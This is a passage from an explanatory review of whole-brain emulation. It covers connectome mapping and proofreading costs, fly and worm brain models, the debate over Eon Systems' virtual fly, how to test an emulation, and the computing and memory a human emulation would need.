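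Google's PATHFINDER, released as a preprint in May 2025, is designed to reduce this work. It starts with fragments of neurons and proposes many ways to join them. A separate model then looks at a larger region and checks whether each assembled shape looks like a real neuron, much as a human proofreader rejects an axon that turns back on itself for no reason. In tests on mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many axon errors as the best earlier method and let a proofreader check up to 84 times as much tissue per hour. Zanichelli and colleagues note that these tests used high-quality electron microscope images, and that other groups still need to confirm the gain on other kinds of data.

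*ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) reports that proofreading was still the bottleneck in 2026. It released more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue for training automated systems. *Probe-EM* (2026), another tracing system, reports cutting manual proofreading time by 33.4 per cent, which is more typical of a single improvement than an 84-fold gain.

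E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. In its PRISM method, a virus carries genes into a living brain and makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins. Researchers later stain for these proteins in several rounds and read the combination as a barcode. If a damaged section interrupts an axon, software can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap and continue tracing the cell. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in mouse hippocampus in which barcodes improved the tracing of genetically labelled neurons. The study did not show that the method can trace every neuron in the tissue.

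A barcode with 25 proteins, each present or absent, has 2^25 or about 34 million possible values. A human brain would have about 2,500 neurons for each value, but most of these would be far apart. Shared barcodes matter more when the neurons are connected. If a neuron has 4,000 partners, the chance that at least one of them shares its barcode is about 4,000 in 34 million, or roughly one in 8,400. About 10 million neurons in the brain would therefore share a barcode with a partner, which agrees with the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues. Software could resolve many of these cases from the neurons' position and shape.

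Getting the genes into the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for delivery through the blood reaches 5 to 20 per cent of the brain's cells. The neurons also have to make the proteins themselves, so a human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain while still alive, and barcodes wouldn't work on a brain that was already preserved.

### What researchers have mapped

| Tissue | Neurons | Published | State of the map |
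|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 302 | 1986 | Complete; traced by hand from several worms |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | About 140,000 | 2024 | Complete and proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimetre | About 120,000 | 2025 | 523 million synapses detected; about 1,700 neurons fully proofread |
| Human temporal cortex, about 1 cubic millimetre | About 16,000 | 2024 | 150 million synapses detected; 104 neurons proofread in the first release |

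The worm map took more than ten years. Researchers now have around ten maps of worm nervous systems, covering both sexes and several stages of development, so they can compare individuals. The fly map comes from one female, and another team finished mapping a male's brain and nerve cord in 2025. Several groups have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and were still proofreading the resulting maps in September 2025. Scientists have already built working models from the worm and fly maps.

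The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project and covers about 0.2 per cent of the brain. Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped the human sample, which came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It makes up slightly less than a millionth of a human brain, and its data filled 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. In both samples, software traced most of the cells, and people fully checked very few of them. The samples also cut through the long axons that link distant brain regions, so even a perfect map of them would not show where many of the signals come from or go.

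Groups are now working on larger pieces of mouse brain, and some aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or about 2 per cent of the whole. *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* (Capon, 2023) describes a multi-institution project, led by Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, to map the mouse hippocampus. *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (Wellcome, 2024) describes a grant to a British laboratory that plans to map complete vertebrate brains and then move on to the mouse. As of September 2025, nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses.

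### What a mouse brain would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping all the neurons in a mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the estimate was $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Wellcome estimated that proofreading would take around 100,000 person-years, or just under three hours per neuron.

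Maximilian Schons, who wrote the essay and also worked on the 2025 report with Zanichelli, argued in 2026 that three advances had cut the cost to about $100 million and the time to about five years. In his version, expansion replaces the electron microscopes, barcodes make the neurons easier to follow, and PATHFINDER does most of the proofreading. Wellcome priced the methods of 2023, while Schons assumed that three newer ones would work together across a whole brain, which nobody has yet shown.

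His figure, which comes to about $1.40 per neuron, can be checked against published imaging speeds. LICONN imaged 0.95 million cubic microns in 6.5 hours. At that speed, a microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres. Imaging a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take one microscope 390 years, or 78 microscopes five years. At an assumed price of $250,000 each, the 78 microscopes would cost about $20 million.

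Schons gives a proofreading rate of 67,200 cubic microns per hour with PATHFINDER. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, as the comparison with manual work suggests, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, which would cost $74 million at $10 an hour. Adding the microscopes brings this to $94 million. That is close to Schons's total, which leaves almost nothing for tissue preparation, barcodes, microscope operators or computing. In its breakdown of the Wellcome estimate, E11 Bio (2024) put computer alignment and tracing alone at $400 million a year for two years. Also, $10 an hour is a low wage for this work. Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, and at those rates the 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, would cost $260 million to $780 million.

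So $100 million looks like the price if everything goes well, including PATHFINDER working as quickly on expansion images as it did on electron microscope images. Several hundred million dollars is easier to defend, and is still a small fraction of Wellcome's estimate, because even partly successful automated proofreading would remove most of the largest expense.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the Zanichelli report, shows the cost per mapped neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards a projected $1 in 2030. Cost per neuron can be misleading when comparing species, because their neurons take up different amounts of tissue. According to the summary, a mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so each mouse neuron requires 20 times as much imaging. Human neurons take up about twice as much tissue as mouse neurons.

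### What a human brain would require

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes, each recording 200 million voxels per second day and night, would take about four years to image a mouse brain. That makes 80 microscope-years. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 2,400 times the volume, so it would take

2,400 × 80 = 192,000 microscope-years.

Counting voxels gives nearly the same answer. One microscope would record about 6.3 × 10^15 voxels in a year, and 1.2 × 10^21 divided by this is about 190,000. A one-year scan would therefore need about 190,000 of the fastest electron microscopes, all working without a break. At the lower effective rate of 100 million voxels per second it would need twice as many. (An estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, 30,000 microscopes for a decade, falls between the two.)

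At $0.5 million to $10 million per instrument, 190,000 of them would cost between $95 billion and $1.9 trillion. The lower figure is unrealistic because 91-beam systems are not at the cheap end of that range. A better guide is Wellcome's mouse estimate, which was $200 million to $300 million for 20 microscopes running for about five years, or $2 million to $3 million per microscope-year. At that rate, imaging a human brain would cost roughly $400 billion to $600 billion.

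The same calculation for expansion microscopy depends almost entirely on the speed of the light microscope.

| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope-year | Microscopes for a one-year human scan |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 200 million voxels per second | 6.3 | 190,000 |
| LICONN as published, 17 million voxels per second | 1.3 | 940,000 |
| LICONN's tissue preparation with a light microscope at 1 billion voxels per second | 77 | 16,000 |

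Nobody has built the system in the last row. Zanichelli and colleagues think LICONN's tissue preparation could work with much faster optics. Some light microscopes have already imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution. If LICONN's preparation could be combined with optics that fast, 16,000 microscopes would cost $4 billion at an assumed price of $250,000 each. That total covers only the microscopes.

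If voxels of 20 nanometres turned out to be small enough, electron microscopy would need about 24,000 microscope-years instead of 190,000. Recording molecular detail would add work. If engineers had to stain and image everything four times to record enough proteins, they would need 64,000 light microscopes instead of 16,000. They would also have to handle about 4,900 litres of gel, the volume of a 1.2-litre brain expanded 16 times in each direction. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has tried expansion at anything near this scale. Distortion that is harmless in a thin slice of mouse brain could make it impossible to match fibres across thousands of human slices.

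The dataset would be large but probably manageable. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would take up about 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15 per cent of one estimate of the world's storage capacity in 2025. But existing compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of 128 without making the tracing worse, reducing the total to about 19 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the data flow with that of particle physics experiments and conclude that a well-funded project could handle it.

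Proofreading would be a bigger obstacle. At PATHFINDER's reported rate, checking a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or about 9 million person-years. Even at $10 an hour this would cost $180 billion, and software would have to cut the remaining human work by another factor of 45 to bring that down to the assumed price of the fast light microscopes.

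## Turning a wiring diagram into a working brain model

A connectome is only a list of connections. It may record that neuron A contacts neuron B at 100 synapses, but not what B does when A fires. To run the list as a model, researchers have to add a rule for how each neuron's voltage changes over time and find the numbers that go into the rule.

### One equation for every neuron

One of the simplest such rules is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and the neuron fires if it reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this rule to 127,400 neurons in the brain of a fruit fly. Their model has two equations:

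dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V_rest is its voltage when nothing is happening, −52 millivolts. The input currently acting on the neuron is g, also in millivolts. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage responds and leaks away. τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, its signal arrives 1.8 milliseconds later and adds an amount w to g:

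w = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is +1 if the upstream neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Its voltage then returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose A excites B through 100 synapses, and signals from A arrive at 0 and 5 milliseconds. Each signal adds 27.5 millivolts to B's input, g. In each one-millisecond step, B's voltage moves by a twentieth of the difference between g and the voltage's height above rest, and g then loses a fifth of its value. If B starts at rest, the first step raises its voltage by 27.5 / 20, or about 1.4 millivolts.

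| Time (ms) | Input g (mV) | Voltage of B (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 |
| 3 | 14.1 | −48.8 |
| 4 | 11.3 | −48.3 |
| 5 | 9.0 + 27.5 = 36.5 | −47.9 |
| 6 | 29.2 | −46.3 |
| 7 | 23.4 | −45.1 |
| 8 | 18.7 | −44.3, so B fires |

The first spike alone would have raised B's voltage by less than 5 millivolts, and B needs 7 to fire. Now suppose neuron C inhibits B through 50 synapses, and its signal arrives at the same time as A's second signal. C's signal subtracts 13.75 from the input, so the voltage peaks just below the threshold and B doesn't fire. If the modeller had mistakenly treated C as excitatory, B would fire even sooner than in the table.

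### What the map leaves out

In these equations, only the number of synapses comes from the wiring diagram. Shiu and colleagues had to get everything else from other sources.

| Unknown | What Shiu and colleagues used |
|---|---|
| Sign of each connection | Software's prediction of each neuron's neurotransmitter |
| Strength of one synapse | One constant for the whole brain, adjusted to fit the feeding circuit |
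| Threshold, leak and delay | One value of each for all neurons, from earlier work |
| Firing without any input | None |
| Neuromodulators and gap junctions | Left out |

Researchers can measure some of these properties directly by putting electrodes into living neurons. They can't do this for every cell in a brain, so they measure a few examples of each cell type and assume the rest are similar. They also need to measure the connections between types. A circuit with 64 cell types has 4,096 possible pairings, although many don't occur.

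Another option is to predict a property from the structure or molecules visible in the scan. Shiu and colleagues used software that identifies the neurotransmitter at each synapse from electron microscope images. But knowing the neurotransmitter isn't always enough to tell whether a synapse excites or inhibits. In flies, glutamate can do either, depending on the receptor, and about 24 per cent of the neurons use it. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding, and its false alarms in one set of tests rose from 1 to 16 per cent. The model was less sensitive to synapse strength. Changing the constant for it by 30 per cent in either direction lowered the model's accuracy from 91 per cent to 85 or 88 per cent.

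The remaining option is to fit the unknown numbers. The modeller chooses something the model should reproduce, such as recorded activity, and calculates how a small change in each number would affect the model's error. A program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands of times. *Jaxley*, a software tool for fitting detailed neuron models this way, adjusted about 106,000 numbers in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. This shows that fitting can handle many unknowns at once, but the network's success with digits isn't evidence that the fitted values match those of any real brain.

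### Why many models fit the same recordings

Suppose neuron A drives B, B drives C, and researchers record only A and C. If each connection multiplies the signal, a model with strengths of 2 and 3 gives the same signal at C as one with strengths of 1 and 6, because both multiply it by 6. Researchers can't tell the two models apart however long they record A and C, but they could by recording B, or by stimulating B directly and recording C.

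Larger networks have far more ways to compensate. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 model networks of part of the hippocampus that all turned similar inputs into distinct outputs. Their connection strengths varied widely, and in one network a whole cell type never fired. A modeller could therefore choose a network that passes every test used to fit it but fails when conditions change.

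*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied how much a connectome narrows the choice. One artificial network, the "teacher", represented a brain. A "student" network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others. They repeated this with teachers built from two real fly circuits, one that controls movement and one that tracks which way the fly is facing.

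With the wiring known, recordings from a small number of neurons let the student model predict the activity of the rest well above chance. Without the wiring, it failed. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity combined, not on the size of the network. If the activity of a million neurons is mostly a mixture of 50 patterns, for example, the number needed depends on the 50. This helps emulation, since nobody will record all 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

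However, the teacher and student followed the same kind of equation, while a real brain follows rules that modellers have partly guessed. "Well above chance" is also a much lower standard than an emulation needs. The recordings would have to come from the brain that engineers will scan, while its owner is alive. The best electrodes record several thousand neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and implanting them in a healthy volunteer requires surgery.

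### Learning, from milliseconds to weeks

The model described so far has fixed connection strengths, but in a living brain they change with experience, through several processes that run at very different speeds.

| Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | A synapse that has just been active briefly releases more neurotransmitter than usual, or less because its supply has run down |
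| Milliseconds apart, repeated over minutes | A synapse strengthens or weakens depending on which of its two neurons fires first |
| Seconds | Dopamine and other neuromodulators affect whether recent activity leaves a lasting change |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses gain or lose receptors, and cells make the proteins that help a change last |
| Hours to days | Neurons turn all their inputs up or down together, which keeps their firing within a normal range |
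| Days to weeks | New synapses form and others disappear, and some memories come to depend less on the hippocampus |

An emulation that learns would need compatible rules for all of these. The scan gives little help because it captures a single moment and destroys the tissue. An image may show a large synapse, but not whether it was growing or shrinking, or what would have made it grow.

To find the rules for how synapses change, researchers can compare the brains of trained and untrained animals, or watch a small number of synapses in living animals. Even if the rules hold in every brain, researchers would need to find them for many kinds of synapse, and some of the experiments would take weeks.

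Small mistakes in a learning rule can also build up. Suppose a model strengthens its average excitatory synapse by 0.1 per cent too much every hour, and nothing corrects the error. After a week the synapses would be 18 per cent too strong, and after a month about twice as strong as they should be. Real neurons have ways to correct such drift, and an emulation would need to copy them.

Most existing models avoid the problem by being frozen. A frozen emulation of a chemist could still answer questions about the chemistry she knew when she was scanned, and hold a thought for as long as her brain activity sustained it. In some ways she would resemble Henry Molaison, an American patient who could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus in 1953. But Molaison could still improve at some physical skills with practice, which a frozen model could not.

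An emulated person who could not form lasting memories might be useful for jobs short enough to finish before she forgot what she was doing. Written notes would help, but she would have to reread them as if someone else had written them. Research usually requires learning over a longer time. A chemist gets better at a problem over months, as failed experiments change what she notices and what she thinks is worth trying. So far, models of animal brains provide very little evidence about how to build an emulation that learns.

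### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, since it has so few neurons and researchers mapped them decades ago. *OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview of an open project to simulate the whole animal, describes joining a framework for modelling the worm's neurons to a model of its body moving through fluid or gel. The project includes the body because movement changes what the worm senses, which changes what its neurons do. Researchers can use the platform for experiments, such as switching off chosen connections, but they still have to find the missing properties of the neurons.

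BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a more recent attempt to model a worm's brain, body and surroundings together. The review *From small brains to smart machines* (2026) describes a model with this design that includes the neurons' shapes, their connections, and data on how living neurons respond. The model's soft body has muscle fibres that contract when neurons excite them. The review suggests that such a model could replace some slow experiments on live worms.

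Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that worm models can now reproduce specific behaviours, which is well short of an emulation. Progress has been slow partly because worm neurons communicate in ways the wiring doesn't show. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread from one neuron to others, because some signals travel outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues mention proposals to stimulate neurons throughout the worm and measure how the others respond, which would supply much of the missing information.

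### Feeding and grooming in the fly

The fly model built by Shiu and colleagues is much cruder than the detailed worm models, since every neuron has the same threshold, leak and delay, but they tested it unusually well. They first activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube, fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the strengths in the map.

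They then compared the model with live flies. They genetically modified flies so that a single type of neuron carried a channel that opens in red light. Shining a laser on a fly then made those neurons fire. They tested 106 types of neuron in or near the feeding area, using ten flies for each, and recorded whether the feeding tube lifted. The people scoring the flies didn't know which type of neuron the laser was activating.

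The model identified 10 of the 14 types that triggered the movement and wrongly predicted that one other type would. It correctly ruled out the remaining 91, so it was right in 101 of 106 cases, or 95 per cent. That overall figure is less informative, because most types had no effect and answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent.

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding the 106 tests. The model was better at identifying which neurons respond to a taste than which ones the fly needs. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. All ten responded in the model and eight triggered MN9, but the model clearly identified only three of the five that flies need to start feeding on sugar.

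Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the model, only the first group activated that neuron strongly, and recordings from live flies showed the same. The model suggested that the second group also activates inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. The constant for synaptic strength had been set using the feeding circuit, so success in the grooming circuit is better evidence for the model than another success in feeding would be.

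The model also made some wrong predictions. Its neurons are silent unless something drives them, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. This probably explains why the model missed one cell type that seems to work by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons. Another type, called Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. The model doesn't include neuropeptides, a class of chemical messengers, and when Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that cells need to make them, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been silenced.

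Each simulation lasted one second. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the firing rates to be accurate, and looked only for broad differences between conditions. Their results support the view that wiring and signs explain a good deal about reflexes, but provide no evidence about memories or how one fly differs from another.

### Vision in the fly

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) used training to fill in the unknowns. It modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly brain that detects motion, and assumed that all neurons of a type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown values. It then trained the network to work out how things move in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

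They did this 50 times from different starting points and compared the results with 26 published studies of real flies. Researchers already knew whether 32 types of neuron respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction across the 50 models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the two families of neurons that detect the direction of movement.

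To test what training contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues also built models with the correct wiring and random values for the unknowns. These models still did well on brightness but did poorly on direction. When the team treated all excitatory neurons as one type and all inhibitory neurons as another, the trained models did about as badly as the random ones, so it matters that the scan can tell cell types apart.

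The 50 models also disagreed in ways that fit the problem Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied. One type of neuron detects upward movement in real flies. It did so in some models, but in others it detected downward movement or had no preference. The correct models were only slightly better at the video task, with an average error of 5.297, compared with 5.316 for the models that detected downward movement and 5.357 for those with no preference. Selecting the models in which this neuron detected upward movement also gave the right answer for two other types of neuron that send it signals, so a single measurement resolved several unknowns.

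Emulating a person would be harder because this method needs a task to train on. The task for a motion-detecting circuit is clear, but nobody can write down what most of a chemist's frontal cortex computes. If engineers trained the emulation to do chemistry, it might do so in some other way than she does, without her memories or habits.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust lands on it, then walks on and starts to eat. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, the company explained how the fly worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

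| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain wiring and synapse counts | Measured in a real fly |
| Signs of the connections | Predicted from images |
| Behaviour of each neuron | The equations used by Shiu and colleagues |
| Vision | The trained model by Lappalainen and colleagues |
| Body, with 87 joints | An existing model based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Link between brain and body | A few output neurons, matched to movements by hand |
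| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord, hunger and learning | Absent or mostly absent |

The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Certain neurons in the brain model signal the fly to turn, and another signals it to walk forward. The trained controllers then convert these signals into leg movements. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from its brain to its nerve cord, and Eon used only a small number of them. Signals from the visual system reach the brain model but hardly affect what the fly does, and Eon describes them as somewhat "decorative".

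So the measured wiring helps determine when the fly feeds, turns or grooms, but not how it moves its legs. Realistic movement is therefore poor evidence that a brain model is right. The fly would walk just as well if its brain were replaced with a joystick for speed and direction. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of a neural network trained on the movements of real flies.

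Andregg's figure of 91 per cent matches the share of correct predictions that Shiu and colleagues reported for the brain model without a body. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives the brain model's accuracy as 95 per cent, which is the result for the 106 types of neuron. Both are respectable scores for the earlier model, but they don't measure how closely the behaviour of Eon's virtual fly matches that of real flies, and neither of Eon's two posts describes a separate test of this.

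Critics objected quickly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, and whether the brain showed the activity that real flies use to keep track of direction. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests before anyone makes such claims.

*The digital sphinx*, a paper from the University of Washington, made the objection with an experiment. The researchers connected a model of a worm's brain to the body of a virtual fly and trained the networks linking them until the fly walked. Since a worm has no legs, its wiring can't contain instructions for using them, so the trained links must have produced much of the walking. The experiment differs from Eon's system, which used hand-chosen links and a brain model already tested on flies. One reviewer pointed out that worm neurons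 can produce rhythms that might help with walking, and another asked the researchers to repeat the test with a random network in place of the worm's brain.

Eon was more cautious in its technical post than in its announcement. It called the fly an integration of existing components and said the work didn't prove that structure alone could recover a fly's full range of behaviour. Andregg had already acknowledged that the fly can't form long-term memories. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and worked on the virtual fly, also co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, so the same small group is building these models and assessing the field.

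Eon's fly doesn't qualify as an emulation by the definition used since 2008, because nobody has shown that it behaves like the particular fly whose brain was mapped, or that most of its internal activity is right. Eon's fly does show that a brain model can run in a loop with a body, which earlier tests of this model had not attempted. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the publication of the male fly map, which includes the nerve cord. A model built from that map could replace some of Eon's hand-made links with measured ones.

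### Mouse cortex and human digital twins

Models of mammal brains are based on much less complete data. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, roughly a thousandth of the neurons in a mouse brain. The model combined maps of wiring with measurements of synapses and cell types, and was trained on recordings of neurons responding to moving stripes. The trained model reproduced the typical behaviour of different cell types and generalised to contrast levels and natural scenes that were absent from its training data.

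This is a good test because natural scenes look very different from stripes. But the model combines data from several kinds of experiment to describe a typical piece of visual cortex, and it doesn't copy what one mouse has learned. Other groups use mouse wiring as a starting point for artificial networks. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks based on MICrONS data that beat ordinary ones at decision tasks. High task performance is useful for designing AI, but it doesn't show whether the network works like the mouse brain.

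Zanichelli and colleagues describe much bigger simulations that approach the size of a human brain. These used simplified neurons to test whether computers could handle that many neurons and connections. We can learn nothing about a person from a simulation with invented wiring, even if it has 86 billion neurons.

Some digital twins are made from scans of living people, but these scans contain far too little detail for an emulation. A typical functional MRI scan divides the brain into cubes about 2 millimetres wide. Going by the piece of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped, one such cube could contain about 130,000 neurons and 1.2 billion synapses. The scanner records one number for the whole cube every second or so. Countless arrangements of the neurons inside each cube would produce the same readings, so the scan can't show which one holds the person's memories.

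### How to test an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard way to judge a brain emulation, although the first shared benchmarks for predicting neural activity now exist. In these benchmarks, a model must predict what the neurons do next from past recordings and the animal's wiring. Ideally, the recordings used for scoring come from different situations than the ones used for fitting, as in the mouse model's test on natural scenes.

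Even a perfect model would not get a perfect score, because neurons are noisy. If a neuron's responses to two showings of the same film have a correlation of 0.6, a model that predicted the neuron's average response exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.77 with its response to either showing. A score of 0.7 might be excellent for that neuron but poor for a very reliable one. Researchers therefore need to repeat each experiment on the animal to measure how consistent its neurons' responses are.

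Interventions, such as silencing the same neurons in the animal and in the model, are better than passive recordings at distinguishing between models that predict those recordings equally well. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* reports that some biological constraints, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved a model's predictions of such experiments in mice. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using stimulation to measure how strongly neurons in the fly affect one another. Its analysis suggests that much of the fly brain's activity involves small, largely independent groups of neurons. If so, researchers could test the groups one at a time.

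The most useful behavioural tests include controls that should fail. A model with shuffled wiring should do worse than one with the real wiring, as it did in the feeding experiment. An emulation should also predict the animal it was copied from better than it predicts another animal, as in the proposed test with two differently trained fish. For a human, the same test could use the person's answers to problems from before the scan, including her mistakes.

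Learning is the hardest thing to test because the original is dead, so researchers can't give the original and the emulation the same training and compare the results. With animals, they could train the emulation on a task alongside living relatives of the original and see whether it learns and forgets at rates within the relatives' normal range. They would need to keep the emulation running for weeks or months of subjective time, with new things to learn throughout, because a fault in the learning rules could take that long to appear. An emulated chemist who passed every test on her first day could still become confused or lose old memories months later.

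## The computing power and memory a human emulation needs

An emulation that runs for months and keeps learning needs a computer that can keep up with a brain the whole time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate what this would take for a human brain running at normal speed. They leave out the computing needed to fit the model beforehand, which could be large but is hard to predict.

### Counting the operations

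The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The FLOP/s a brain model needs is roughly the number of parts in the model, times the operations needed to update one part, times the number of updates per second.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two models. In the simpler one, neurons work much as they do in the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, and each synapse has a fixed strength. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, and each synapse becomes briefly stronger or weaker after use. Neither model includes lasting learning, so an emulation based on either could not form new long-term memories. Both also leave out neuromodulators and glia.

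The detailed model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo posted on the forum LessWrong, takes the cost of each part from the data that Zanichelli and colleagues published. One neuron needs 345 operations per step, and one synapse needs 8. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, this gives:

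Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 345 × 10^4 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is between the 2008 estimates for levels 4 and 5. Synapses account for 98 per cent of it. The figure for neurons looks reasonable because it works out at 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, within the range of a few hundred to well over a thousand that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a single compartment with ion channels.

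In the simpler model, each neuron takes only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, or between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for all the brain's neurons. If the program also updated every synapse separately at each step, at an assumed four operations each, the synapses would take 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, half as much as the detailed model. But the effects of fixed synapses add up, so the program can keep one running total of the input to each neuron, as the fly model does, and look up a synapse only when a spike arrives. The simpler model might then need only a few times 10^15 FLOP/s, thousands of times less than the detailed one.

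The detailed model might also be too simple. Zanichelli and colleagues note that very detailed neuron models could need hundreds of compartments. With 500 compartments per neuron, simulating the neurons alone would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Zanichelli and colleagues think the detailed model is within reach of the largest AI clusters. Their example is xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100 chips (Nvidia processors designed for AI) could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. However, that speed comes from special circuits for multiplying large blocks of numbers, which, according to the memo, a brain model's scattered calculations can't use. An H100's ordinary circuits perform about 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or 130 trillion on less precise 16-bit numbers. At the higher speed, 100,000 chips would provide 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, slightly less than the detailed model needs.

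### Storing the synapses and moving the data

A processor has to fetch a synapse's current state from memory before it can update it. The detailed model uses 16 bytes per synapse, so 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. The neurons need very little memory by comparison.

Learning requires more memory because the emulation must also store data about each synapse, such as its recent spikes, its calcium level and whether a change should last. The memo allows another 16 bytes per synapse, bringing the total to 5.4 petabytes. Using 16-bit numbers could reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes, or 4.5 if the learning variables stay at 32 bits.

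A neuron's voltage and synaptic strengths may well need more than 16 bits of precision. Near −50 millivolts, for example, a 16-bit number can record voltage only in steps of about 0.03 millivolts. If the voltage drifts by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, it should change by 0.01 millivolts in each 0.1-millisecond step of the model, but the computer rounds this to no change. Slow changes in synaptic strength could disappear in the same way, and the emulation would fail to learn even though its learning rules were correct.

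Moving the data is harder than storing it if the program updates every synapse at every step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second, so it takes 27 milliseconds to read its whole memory. The model has to read it every 0.1 milliseconds, so a chip with its memory full of synapses would run about 270 times too slowly.

Engineers could spread the synapses over more chips. A model without learning would need 34,000 chips to hold the synapses and 209,000 to do the arithmetic at 32 bits, but nine million to read the data fast enough. If reusing data cut the traffic tenfold, as the memo assumes, the model would still need 900,000.

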